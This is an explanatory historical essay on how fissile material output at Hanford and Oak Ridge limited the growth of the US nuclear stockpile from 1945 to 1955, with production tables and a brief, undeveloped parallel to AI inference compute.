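# Fissile material output as the limit on nuclear stockpiles after a first test, and the parallel with AI inference compute

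## What a first test proves and what an arsenal needs

A successful nuclear test shows that a state's bomb design works. The number of bombs the state can then build is usually explained by how fast its plants produce fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in which a bomb's chain reaction takes place. The United States carried out the world's first nuclear test on 16 July 1945 and dropped two bombs on Japan the following month, but it took years to build a large arsenal. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002), a history of the American weapons complex, puts the stockpile at nine weapons in June 1946, 13 in 1947, 1,169 in 1953 and 22,229 in 1961. In 1959 and 1960 the complex was building more than 7,000 weapons a year.

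A possible parallel in artificial intelligence is a company that has trained a powerful model but lacks the computing capacity to run many copies of it. How good the comparison is depends partly on what limited the number of bombs a country could build after its first test.

### The test and the core

By 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had two bomb designs. One used uranium. The other used plutonium and relied on implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the core, the part of the bomb that holds the fissile material. According to *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, an official history (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), the scientists were certain the uranium design would work but feared the plutonium design might fizzle, so they tested the plutonium bomb. The uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August without a full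 test, and a second plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later.

The July test therefore showed that one design worked, and scientists did not have to prove it again for later bombs of that design. But the test used up its plutonium core, and the Nagasaki bomb and every weapon after it each needed a core of their own.

Fissile material is material that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. The two main ways to get it both start from natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, an isotope that cannot sustain this reaction. The uranium-235 that can sustain it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. One way is to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. The United States built its wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

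The alternative is to make plutonium, an element that hardly occurs in nature. Inside a production reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and a chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the uranium. The wartime Manhattan Project had three such reactors at Hanford, Washington.

Either way, the material arrives a little at a time. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the output of both sites from partly declassified records. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium. In early March 1945 Oak Ridge was shipping about 200 grams a day, a rate that would have taken about 320 days to supply one such bomb. By mid-August the rate had passed 630 grams a day, which cut the time to about 100 days. Wellerstein estimates that there would have been enough material for a second bomb of this type in mid-September 1945, although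 a straight-line reading of his table gives a date closer to the end of the month. If the war had continued with only this type of bomb, Oak Ridge's output would have set the interval between attacks.

### Counting bombs by their material

A simple piece of accounting connects the output of the plants to the number of weapons. Let *M* be all the fissile material of a given kind that a country has produced, *C* the amount that its tests and wartime use have consumed, and *m* the amount that goes into each bomb. Then

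number of bombs that the material allows = (*M* − *C*) ÷ *m*

provided that all the other parts exist. Weapons that a country retires do not belong in *C*, because it can recover their material and use it again. Nor is *m* a constant. A composite core, which combines plutonium with HEU, makes scarce plutonium go further, and halving the plutonium in each bomb does as much for the count as doubling the plutonium on hand.

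Extra plutonium yields more bombs only if there are enough other parts. Suppose a country can produce enough plutonium each month for three cores, enough initiators for four bombs and enough casings for ten. (An initiator was a short-lived component that supplied the neutrons to start the chain reaction in early bombs.) The country will complete three bombs a month. Doubling the casings or the initiators would add nothing. Doubling the plutonium would raise output only to four, because it would have material for six cores but initiators for only four bombs. The binding constraint is economists' term for the input whose shortage sets total output at a given time. Plutonium is the binding constraint at first, and initiators take its place once the plutonium supply has doubled.

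The formula therefore gives a ceiling, and the actual stockpile may fall well below it. Wellerstein's figures imply that Hanford had separated roughly 199 kg of plutonium by June 1946, of which the test and the Nagasaki bomb had consumed about 12 kg. Dividing the remainder by the 6.2 kg in a Nagasaki-type bomb gives about 30 core-equivalents, meaning enough plutonium for 30 such cores, whether or not the bombs were finished. The actual stockpile was nine. Wellerstein took his plutonium figures from a barely legible microfilm graph whose scale he had to infer, so the 30 is approximate, but an error of a few kilograms would not close the gap. Some of the plutonium may have been in transit or in processing. Other parts may also have been short, in which case plutonium was not the binding constraint that year, even with so small a stockpile.

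### The American stockpile, 1945–1955

The official yearly totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Many books and websites instead print a higher series, which appears in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of historical statistics, gives the same higher totals. The two series appear side by side below, along with the official numbers of weapons built and retired each year.

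| Year | Official stockpile | Built | Retired | NRDC series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 241 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 17 | 1,436 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 535 | 1 | 2,063 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 806 | 87 | 3,057 |

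The NRDC and official figures for the early years differ mostly because they were counted at different times of year. For 1947 the NRDC figure is about two and a half times the official one. The Energy Department's fact sheet gives no date within the year, but Loeber places the count of nine in June 1946, and the chart in Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) arranges the same official data by fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. NRDC appears to count at the end of the calendar year, and the stockpile was growing so fast that six months made a large difference.

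Each NRDC figure from 1945 to 1960 is the average of two neighbouring official totals, rounded up where the average ends in a half. The 11 for 1946 is halfway between 9 and 13, and the 1,436 for 1953 is halfway between 1,169 and 1,703. The compilers almost certainly treated the official figures as mid-year counts and assumed steady growth from each to the next. If so, the higher NRDC series is not an independent check on the official one. The assumption of steady growth may also be wrong. The 32 for the end of 1947 is correct only if half of the growth from 13 to 50 had happened by December, and neither table shows that it had.

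The first official entry, two weapons for 1945, is hard to reconcile with its date of 30 June, which was more than two weeks before the first test and before Oak Ridge had shipped enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to the fact sheet, later review of the records may change its quantities. Little depends on the 1945 figure, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of one or two weapons in these years.

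Literature from before December 1993 may give different numbers, because the government kept the totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until then and outsiders had to estimate them. Outside estimates from the 1980s ran as high as about 700 weapons for 1950. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, objected to the secrecy in a 1949 speech, asking, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes the speech, in which he complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The official count for 1949 was 170. Wellerstein points out that governments guarded the output of the plants even more closely than the count, since anyone who knew the output could estimate how many bombs it allowed.

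In 1950 the stockpile grew by 129 weapons, but the complex built 264 and retired 135. The Energy Department counts a weapon as retired when it leaves the stockpile for conversion or modification as well as for disposal, so many of the 264 may have contained material from old weapons. A year's growth in the stockpile is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons were built, which is itself a poor guide to how much new plutonium or uranium the plants supplied.

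What counts as a weapon has changed too. NNSA, the agency that now runs the American weapons complex, counts warheads ready for use and inactive ones in storage as part of the stockpile, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In the 1940s the stockpile consisted of unassembled bombs. Even in July 1950, after the Korean War had begun, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked to send only non-nuclear components to bases in Britain. The cores would have had to follow by air.

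### The two claims

Decisions made at the time lend some support to the claim that the output of fissile material set the pace at which the stockpile grew. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over bomb production in January 1947, warned President Truman that the supply of weapons did not meet the country's security requirements. Anders and colleagues describe how it then dealt with operating problems in the Hanford reactors, decided to build two more there and stepped up enrichment at Oak Ridge. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs concluded that they needed far more bombs than the Commission's plants could then produce. In October 1950 Truman approved a further expansion at a cost of $1.4 billion, as much as all the Manhattan Project's facilities had cost. A government that already had more plutonium and uranium than it could put into bombs would have had little reason to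 spend this much.

But the government was also spending on other parts of weapons production. Loeber lists four sites that joined the weapons complex in 1947, none of which produced fissile material. They made explosives, metal cases and initiators, and assembled weapons. These sites, and the gap between 30 core-equivalents and nine weapons in June 1946, suggest that what limited the stockpile may have differed from year to year.

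The United States may also not always have wanted bombs as fast as it could make them. A shortage of material limits a stockpile only if someone is trying to build more. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that it would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, once an international system of control was in place. A government making such an offer could conceivably have felt less urgency about the tenth bomb than the Joint Chiefs felt about the two-hundredth in 1949. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, calls the size of the much larger later arsenals arbitrary and attributes their growth to rivalry between the armed services, faith in technical superiority and an overactive idea of deterrence. His argument is about what the services asked for, and it is compatible with a real shortage of material in the 1940s.

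The second claim, that a first detonation therefore gave a state little usable military capability, does not follow from the first alone. Even if fissile material did limit the United States to a handful of bombs, their military usefulness still depended on the targets, on the aircraft and crews that could reach them, and on how quickly a team could assemble a bomb from its parts. Two bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, when the United States had command of the air and Japan had no nuclear weapons. Because the size of the stockpile was secret, an opponent had to decide how to act without knowing whether the Americans had five bombs or five hundred.

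## How much plutonium American reactors made, 1944–1955

Nearly all American plutonium came from Hanford until December 1953, when the first reactor started up at a second site in South Carolina. The amount depended mainly on how many reactors were running at Hanford and at what power. The plutonium in a reactor's fuel then had to go through several more steps, which together took months, before Los Alamos could put it into a bomb.

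### From uranium fuel to Los Alamos

Each of the three wartime reactors held about 200 tons of natural uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, part of an online history of the Manhattan Project. When uranium-235 atoms in the fuel split, they released neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more uranium-235 and kept the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 atoms absorbed others and became uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then, within days, into plutonium-239. The plutonium built up slowly throughout the fuel, and from time to time the operators replaced several tons of fuel with fresh uranium.

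Uranium was itself scarce. *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), reports that in March 1947 the Commission expected to receive 3,125 tons of uranium oxide over the following year. Most would come from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, and nearly all would go into production as soon as it arrived.

Fuel straight from a reactor is so radioactive that operators normally left it to cool before processing it. Hanford's operators usually waited 90 to 100 days, according to In Time and Place's *Plutonium Production*, a teaching resource. In December 1949 they processed some fuel after only 16 days, in an experiment called the Green Run, which caused the site's largest release of radioactive iodine-131. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so about a quarter of it remained after 16 days, whereas less than a thousandth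 would have remained after 90.

The Soviet Union was then using the shorter cooling time. Shorter cooling delivers plutonium sooner but does not change how much a reactor makes each month, so *In Time and Place* is right only in a limited sense when it credits shorter cooling with greater production. A site that makes 20 kg a month and cuts its cooling time by 80 days gets about 53 kg early, once, and then goes on delivering 20 kg a month. For a country with hardly any bombs, getting that 53 kg nearly three months early could matter a great deal.

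After the fuel cooled, a chemical plant separated out the plutonium. The wartime process sent the uranium to underground tanks along with the waste, so the Commission was discarding most of its uranium while ore was short. A newer process, Redox, recovered both metals. It did not begin operating until January 1952, according to *Legend and Legacy*, a history of the Hanford site (Gerber 1992). The uranium Redox saved could help keep the reactors supplied, though the process did not increase the plutonium in a ton of fuel.

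The last step, from separation at Hanford to an entry in the Los Alamos inventory, was comparatively quick. Wellerstein estimates that it took about ten days. Once a week Hanford packed its finished plutonium into wooden boxes and trucked it to Los Alamos, a 36-hour journey.

Hanford's plutonium output lagged months behind the startup of its reactors. B Reactor started up in September 1944, but its chain reaction soon stopped because it had produced xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons, and the operators had to wait a few days for the xenon to decay. D Reactor followed in December and F Reactor in February 1945. By the end of March, six months after B had started, Hanford had separated less than 1 kg of plutonium. Output did not reach 20 kg a month until October 1945.

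### What three reactors could make in a month

A reactor's heat output is a good guide to how much plutonium it makes. Every fission releases roughly the same amount of energy, along with two or three neutrons. One neutron has to cause the next fission, some escape or are absorbed by other materials, and many of the rest turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Reactors like Hanford's made a little under 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, the heat from one megawatt (MW) sustained for a day.

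Monthly output is then

power in megawatts × days × grams per megawatt-day

The three wartime reactors each had a design power of 250 MW, for a total of 750 MW. At 0.9 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, they would make 750 × 30 × 0.9 = 20,250 grams, or about 20 kg, in a 30-day month, enough for a little over three Nagasaki-type cores. In a full year they would make about 246 kg, enough for about 40 cores.

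Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* (1994) later used the same reasoning to check the government's accounts, comparing the official production records with independent calculations from the reactors' heat output. The calculations supported the records, which put Hanford's lifetime production at 67.4 tonnes, about 1.5 tonnes more than an earlier, preliminary total. That difference is about five times as much plutonium as Hanford had separated by April 1947.

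The amount of plutonium calculated from reactor heat differs slightly from the amount the separation plants recovered, and the notes to the Department of Energy's production tables include adjustments for the difference.

### Reconstructing the monthly figures

Wellerstein's plutonium figures come from a microfilm graph in the Manhattan Project's secret official history. The government deleted the graph when it released the volume in 2014, but he found two copies from a 1991 release in a database of Hanford documents. He measured the height of the curves in pixels and worked out the scale from similar graphs in the same file. One curve appeared to show the running total of separated plutonium, in kilograms.

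Two other sets of records support this reading. Hanford's shipping documents for the first four months of 1947 list 9.2, 8.6, 9.6 and 8.6 kg, a total of 36 kg. The curve gives about 33 kg for the same period, and most of the shortfall is in April. A graph of the plutonium that Los Alamos had received reaches about 27.6 kg on 29 August 1945, while the Hanford curve stands at 32.8 kg at the end of that month. Wellerstein considered whether the Hanford figures might refer to a heavier plutonium compound, but thought the delay in shipping was a better explanation. Ten days' production at the August rate is about 4 kg, which would account for most of the gap of about 5 kg.

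One pixel corresponds to about 1.2 kg. This matters little for a running total of 200 kg, but each month's output is the difference between two readings, and both could be wrong. Three-month averages are more reliable, so the table below gives those. The core-equivalents are the running totals divided by 6.2 kg.

| Three months ending | Total separated (kg) | Average per month (kg) | Core-equivalents |
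|---|---|---|---|
| March 1945 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| June 1945 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| September 1945 | 44.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| December 1945 | 102.0 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| March 1946 | 151.3 | 16.4 | 24.4 |
| June 1946 | 198.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| September 1946 | 236.3 | 12.5 | 38.1 |
| December 1946 | 269.1 | 10.9 | 43.4 |
| March 1947 | 295.9 | 8.9 | 47.7 |

Some of these core-equivalents differ from the ones Wellerstein published because four entries in his last column do not match his own kilograms. For September 1945 he gives 7.4, but the correct value is 7.2. For January, February and March 1946 he gives 22.0, 24.0 and 25.2, but the correct values are 19.6, 22.0 and 24.4. The errors are small, though the largest, in January 1946, amounts to more than two bombs.

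The table counts all the plutonium Hanford had separated, including about 12 kg used in 1945 and about 12 kg more used in two Pacific tests in mid-1946. The total reached 302 kg by April 1947. Subtracting the roughly 24 kg already used leaves enough for about 45 Nagasaki-type cores.

Wellerstein's highest monthly figure is 21.5 kg, for November 1945. That is slightly more than the 20 kg calculated from the reactors' design power, but the difference is within the error of reading the graph. The two figures also need not match exactly, because the plutonium Hanford separated in November had formed months earlier. The average from October to January was 19.3 kg a month, so the three reactors seem to have been performing roughly as designed.

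The graph's second curve, which Wellerstein guesses shows tons of irradiated uranium, may offer a further test. If he is right, Hanford had processed only about 383 tons by April 1947, although filling its three reactors once took about 600 tons. It seems unlikely that the operators had replaced less than two-thirds of one load in more than two years.

The curve fits much better as a measure of heat in megawatt-days. Between the end of July and the end of December 1945, it rises by about 115,500. Three reactors running at 250 MW for those 153 days would have produced 114,750 megawatt-days. Over the last nine months of 1946, it rises more slowly, at a rate equivalent to about 400 MW, which is plausible for two 250 MW reactors running below full power. The curve may include only the heat from fuel already removed from the reactors, but this makes little difference to the rate when reactors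 run steadily.

If this reading is right, the graph also gives an estimate of Hanford's plutonium yield. Dividing the 302 kg separated by April 1947 by about 383,000 megawatt-days of heat gives 0.79 gram per megawatt-day. That must be too low, because some of the fuel was still cooling. Counting only the heat up to the end of December 1946 raises the result to 0.91. At a yield of 0.9, the plutonium appears two to three months after the heat from the reactions that made it. This interval is closer to the cooling times Hanford used than the 30 to 50 days Wellerstein gives for the gap between the curves.

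### Why output fell after the war

By early 1947 Hanford was producing less than half as much plutonium as at its peak. Hewlett and Duncan explain that months of continuous running in 1945 had made the large block of graphite inside each reactor expand, distorting the tubes that held the uranium and carried the cooling water. Unless someone found a way to stop the expansion, all three reactors might be unusable within a few years. The Army therefore shut down B, the oldest, keeping it in reserve, and ran D and F at reduced power to make them last longer.

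By a rough estimate from reactor yields, closing B reduced output by nearly 7 kg a month, from about 20 kg with all three reactors at full power to 13.5 kg. Shipments in early 1947 averaged only 9 kg a month, which implies that D and F were running at about two-thirds of their design power, reducing output by about another 4.5 kg.

Historians disagree about when the B reactor closed. Wellerstein dates it to March 1946, Hewlett and Duncan to early 1946, and Gerber to December 1946. The earlier date fits the production figures better, because output had already fallen below 10 kg a month by September. The plutonium separated that month came from fuel that had left the reactors in early summer or before.

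Gerber also writes that the Army closed B to preserve it as a future source of polonium-210, the material in the initiators of early bombs. This is compatible with concern about the graphite, since B could make polonium later only if it still worked. But she attributes the slowdown partly to policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled that after the war there was no national policy on atomic energy, and that he had to run the project as he thought best. The project adopted savings that reduced output, and Hanford's workforce fell from 10,000 to 5,000 between September 1945 and December 1946.

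The low output of 1946 was therefore partly the Army's choice, as well as a result of damage to the reactors. The Army could have run all three harder and risked losing them sooner, and in wartime it might well have done so. But the war was over and there was no agreement on what the bombs were for, so the Army chose to protect the reactors, which meant a smaller supply of plutonium for the next two years.

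Hewlett and Duncan call the output of March 1947 a fraction of the wartime rate. But by Wellerstein's figures, Hanford separated more plutonium that month than in June or July 1945, the last two full months of the war. Its output had fallen from a high reached in the autumn of 1945, after Japan surrendered.

### The decision to build more reactors

The Commission inherited these problems in January 1947. Its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of March to decide what was most urgent. They ranked weapons research at Los Alamos first, Redox second and new Hanford reactors a close third. They gave much lower priority to prolonging the life of the old reactors. The chemist Glenn Seaborg reported that a substantial increase in plutonium would depend more on new Hanford reactors than on breeders, experimental reactors intended to make more fissile material than they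 consumed. On 3 April the Commission told President Truman that the existing reactors were in poor condition.

That spring the Commission directed General Electric, which by then operated Hanford, to build two new reactors, H and DR. The public announcement came in August. The expansion, which included a plant for turning plutonium into metal and new housing, cost $350 million, compared with $230 million for the original wartime site, although prices had risen in between. According to Gerber, it was the largest peacetime construction project in American history to that point. By the summer of 1948 about 12,000 construction workers were living in a temporary settlement nearby.

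The new reactors were at first intended as much for insurance as for expansion, and the Commission tentatively planned to replace all three old reactors with them. H had a design power of 400 MW and DR 250 MW, for a total of 650 MW, compared with the 750 MW that the old reactors had supplied in 1945. The new reactors ended up adding to Hanford's capacity because the old ones remained usable. B went back into service in 1948, the first increase in capacity after the war, and like D and F it ran well into the 1960s. At design power, B could make about 80 kg of plutonium a year.

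H started up in October 1949 and DR a year later. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War had begun in June 1950. The expansion that Truman approved in October 1950 included a second reactor site, on the Savannah River in South Carolina, where five reactors started up between December 1953 and March 1955. The Commission also added a sixth reactor at Hanford, C, which started up in November 1952. Gerber includes C in the expansion of 1950 to 1952, and Hewlett and Duncan discuss construction at both sites in their account of events in 1951, so the decision to build it probably dates from late 1950 or 1951.

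Hanford's next two reactors, KW and KE, were far larger, with a design power of 1,800 MW each. They more likely originated in a presidential decision to expand production, which Hewlett and Duncan place in 1952, while Truman was still in office, than in the policies of President Eisenhower. Gerber associates the reactors with Eisenhower, who wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on conventional forces. But he took office in January 1953, builders had already completed 13 percent of the two reactors by the end of that May, and KW started up only two years after he took office. His policies may have strengthened the case for finishing them.

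The table lists the additions, with start-up dates and design powers from the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. The figures in the last column are design power multiplied by 365 days and 0.9 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, then rounded. For Savannah River, this gives an upper limit because the Department says only that each reactor had a design power of less than 500 MW.

| Reactor | Decision | Start-up | Lead time | Design power (MW) | Plutonium per year (kg) |
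|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford H | Spring 1947 | October 1949 | 2½ years | 400 | 130 |
| Hanford DR | Spring 1947 | October 1950 | 3½ years | 250 | 80 |
| Hanford C | 1950–51 | November 1952 | Up to about 2 years | 650 | 210 |
| Savannah River R | October 1950 | December 1953 | 3 years 2 months | Under 500 | Up to 160 |
| Savannah River P | October 1950 | February 1954 | 3 years 4 months | Under 500 | Up to 160 |
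| Savannah River L | October 1950 | July 1954 | 3 years 9 months | Under 500 | Up to 160 |
| Savannah River K | October 1950 | October 1954 | 4 years | Under 500 | Up to 160 |
| Savannah River C | October 1950 | March 1955 | 4 years 5 months | Under 500 | Up to 160 |
| Hanford KW | 1952 | January 1955 | About 3 years | 1,800 | 590 |
| Hanford KE | 1952 | April 1955 | About 3 years | 1,800 | 590 |

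Actual output could be lower or higher than these figures. It could be lower because no reactor runs at full power every day of the year, and because the Savannah River reactors also made tritium, a form of hydrogen that the Commission wanted for the hydrogen bomb. A neutron used to make tritium cannot make plutonium. Output could be higher because engineers raised the power of existing reactors well above the original design, so the older ones could eventually produce much more than the table shows.

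These upgrades eventually added more capacity than the new reactors did. The eight Hanford reactors running in 1955 had a combined design power of 5,650 MW. According to Department of Energy figures, they could sustain about 21,000 MW by the early 1960s, even with a Commission limit on the two largest. Only three of the eight had existed during the war, although Gerber writes that all eight were by then running at nearly ten times their wartime power. B had the largest proportional increase, from 250 to 2,210 MW, while the two K reactors had little more than doubled their original 1,800 MW each.

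### How long a decision took to become plutonium

At design power, the five Hanford reactors running at the end of 1950 could make about 460 kg of plutonium a year. The C reactor raised this to about 670 kg by the end of 1952. By April 1955, the eight Hanford reactors could make nearly 1,900 kg a year, and Savannah River could add up to about 800 kg. KW and KE, which both started up in 1955, accounted for almost two-thirds of the Hanford total.

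A reactor's first useful plutonium also came months after start-up, because the fuel had to spend time in the reactor, cool for about three months and go through separation. A decision to build a reactor therefore took around three years or more to increase the supply of plutonium for bombs, though the fastest case, C, probably took more than two.

If the official stockpile figures are mid-year counts, the reactors that the Commission ordered in 1947 cannot have contributed to the stockpile's growth from 13 weapons in 1947 to 170 in 1949, because H had not yet started up. On the same assumption, the 299 weapons of mid-1950 can have contained little plutonium from H and none from DR, and the K reactors can have contributed almost nothing to the 2,422 weapons of mid-1955.

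The new reactors help explain how the United States could keep building so many weapons during the 1950s, but not the first jump in the stockpile. That jump had to come from plutonium that Hanford's three old reactors had already made or were making, from enriched uranium, and from bomb designs that needed less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb.

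## Enriched uranium and bombs that needed less plutonium

Unlike plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) became more plentiful after the war. In 1946, as Hanford's plutonium output fell, Oak Ridge shipped more than three times as much HEU to Los Alamos as it had in total before then. The government got many more bombs by using this uranium in place of some or all of the plutonium in implosion bombs than it would have by building more bombs of the Hiroshima type.

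### Why capacity limits an enrichment plant's output

A chemical plant can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, but uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the small difference in their weight. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), an official history released in 2006, describes how American plants did this in its chapter *Uranium Production and Utilization*. Nearly all American highly enriched uranium came from gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a gas containing uranium against a barrier full of tiny holes. The molecules with uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so the gas on the far side contains a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. A single pass achieves very little, so the plant sends the enriched gas on to another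 barrier, returns the rest to an earlier one, and repeats the process thousands of times.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of units in a kilogram of HEU depends on how enriched the starting material and the product are, and on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. Once the operators have settled these, the plant's capacity determines its yearly output:

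HEU per year = SWU per year ÷ SWU per kilogram of HEU

Operators can get more HEU from the same plant by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Waste from the American plants typically contained 0.2 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, compared with 0.711 percent in natural uranium, so the plants recovered between about 44 and 72 percent of the uranium-235. At the lower rate of recovery, each kilogram of HEU takes less separative work but more natural uranium, which was unattractive in 1947, when ore was short. A large increase in output required more plants. The United States produced about 2 tonnes of HEU in 1950, with one enrichment site, and about 96 tonnes in 1960, with three sites working as a single complex.

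### What Oak Ridge shipped in 1945 and 1946

During the war Oak Ridge combined two main methods of enriching uranium. A gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, enriched it part of the way, and an electromagnetic plant, Y-12, completed the enrichment. Y-12 needed huge magnets and copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 14,600 tons of silver from the Treasury to make the coils. The table gives Y-12's running total of shipments to Los Alamos, which Wellerstein worked out from a graph and figures in the Manhattan Project's secret history. The last column divides each total by the 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb.

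| Date | HEU shipped so far (kg) | Uranium-235 content | Hiroshima-type bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1945 | 64 | 82% | 1.0 |
| 9 September 1945 | 104 | 85% | 1.6 |
| 2 December 1945 | 205 | 89% | 3.2 |
| 30 December 1945 | 257 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 29 December 1946 | 1,096 | 95% | 17.1 |

These figures are more reliable than the ones for plutonium because the uranium graph is legible and has a known scale. But the graph shows only the uranium-235 in each shipment, so Wellerstein had to calculate the total weight from the enrichment level. He was unsure whether the enrichment figures were for the latest batch or an average of everything shipped so far, but he thought the difference was small.

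The last column also understates the improvement at Oak Ridge, because the later uranium was purer than the Hiroshima bomb's, which was about 80 percent uranium-235. Counting only the uranium-235, shipments to the end of 1946 were equivalent to about 20 such bombs rather than 17.

A programme that relied on uranium bombs alone would have been slow at first. If shipments grew steadily between the dates in the table, Oak Ridge had supplied enough uranium for a second bomb by the end of September 1945, a third by about 21 November and a fourth by the end of December. The gaps of 74, 53 and 39 days average 55, which fits Wellerstein's estimate of about two months between bombs. In 1946 the average gap would have been 28 days. By the end of 1945, Hanford had separated enough plutonium for 16 bombs, compared with four from uranium, including the one already used.

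*Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Department of Energy's history, puts Y-12's output through 1946 at 915 kg, compared with 1,096 kg in Wellerstein's table. Of the 915 kg, 238 kg was of much lower enrichment, which leaves 676 kg. The Department probably used fiscal years, so its figure for 1946 stops at the end of June. Straight-line interpolation of Wellerstein's shipments gives almost exactly 676 kg for 30 June 1946. The match is partly luck, because shipments did not grow at a perfectly steady rate, but the six-month difference in dates is enough to explain the gap between 676 kg and 1,096 kg.

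The Department's national totals for 1945 and 1946 are also misleading because they include about 4.4 tonnes of HEU from K-25, most of it less than 30 percent uranium-235. *Highly Enriched Uranium* explains that the Oak Ridge operators fed this material into Y-12 for further enrichment, so adding the output of both plants counts some of the uranium twice. Of the 3.8 tonnes listed for 1946, only about 0.6 tonnes had reached 90 percent.

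### Plentiful uranium, scarce plutonium

By the end of 1946 Oak Ridge had shipped 1,096 kg of HEU, about four times the 269 kg of plutonium that Hanford had separated. Oak Ridge had been shipping around 70 kg a month since the spring, while Hanford had averaged only about 11 kg a month since September, so the gap was widening. But a Hiroshima-type bomb needed about ten times as much fissile material by weight as a Nagasaki-type bomb, so the HEU was enough for only 17 Hiroshima-type bombs, while the plutonium was enough for 43 Nagasaki-type cores.

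The Hiroshima bomb needed so much uranium because it wasted nearly all of it. A bomb blows itself apart almost as soon as the chain reaction takes hold, and atoms that have not split by then add nothing to the explosion. Less than 1 kg of the Hiroshima bomb's 64 kg of uranium split, compared with about 1 kg of the Nagasaki bomb's 6.2 kg of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb only brought its uranium together, while the Nagasaki bomb used implosion to compress its plutonium, which let the chain reaction go much further before the core flew apart.

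The waste came mostly from the design of the Hiroshima bomb, so there was a strong case for putting uranium into implosion bombs. By July 1945 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and General Groves were considering composite cores of plutonium and uranium. Wellerstein thinks that if the war had continued, the United States would probably have made implosion bombs with these cores instead of more bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima. His figure of two months between uranium bombs therefore applies to the Hiroshima design, not to how often the United States would have used atomic bombs.

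### Composite cores and Operation Sandstone

Composite cores had entered the stockpile by the end of 1947, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*. They went into the Mark III, a version of the Nagasaki bomb that was easier to produce. Chuck Hansen, a historian of American nuclear weapons, counted 50 cores in the stockpile in January 1948, of which 41 were composite and nine were pure plutonium.

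Los Alamos tested new bomb designs in Operation Sandstone, at Enewetak atoll in April and May 1948. The 1946 tests at Bikini atoll had measured what existing bombs did to warships and had not advanced their design. *Operation SANDSTONE*, a short history from the laboratory, says the new designs were needed partly because of problems producing fissile material. It gives the yields of the three explosions, X-Ray, Yoke and Zebra, as 37, 49 and 18 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki explosion was about 21 kilotons.

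The scientists already believed that the new designs were better than the wartime ones but did not know by how much. *Test Operations*, a chapter of the official report on Sandstone, says that one of the main aims was to measure the new designs' yield and efficiency (the share of the fissile material that split). The highest-priority experiment was a chemical analysis of air samples, which pilotless aircraft collected after each explosion and transport planes rushed to Los Alamos.

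Yoke had the largest yield of any nuclear explosion up to that time, but its designers considered it wasteful of material. Zebra had less than half that yield but used its material so efficiently that the design went into production almost at once. X-Ray had a composite core, while Yoke and Zebra used only uranium. Implosion bombs no longer had to contain plutonium, and Oak Ridge's uranium could now add to the stockpile without the waste of the Hiroshima design.

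Norris and colleagues report that the design improvement tested at Sandstone gave 75 percent more yield from the same amount of fissile material. This figure should be treated with some caution because it dates from the 1980s, and the same work put the 1950 stockpile at more than twice the official count. The same 75 percent also appears elsewhere as the increase in the explosive power of the whole stockpile, which depends on the number of bombs as well as their design.

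The Commission could use the improvement to make more powerful bombs, more bombs, or some of each. Even if the figure is right, the same material would not necessarily make 75 percent more bombs. The increase depended on how much yield each bomb lost when it used less material, and that loss was not necessarily proportional to the reduction in material.

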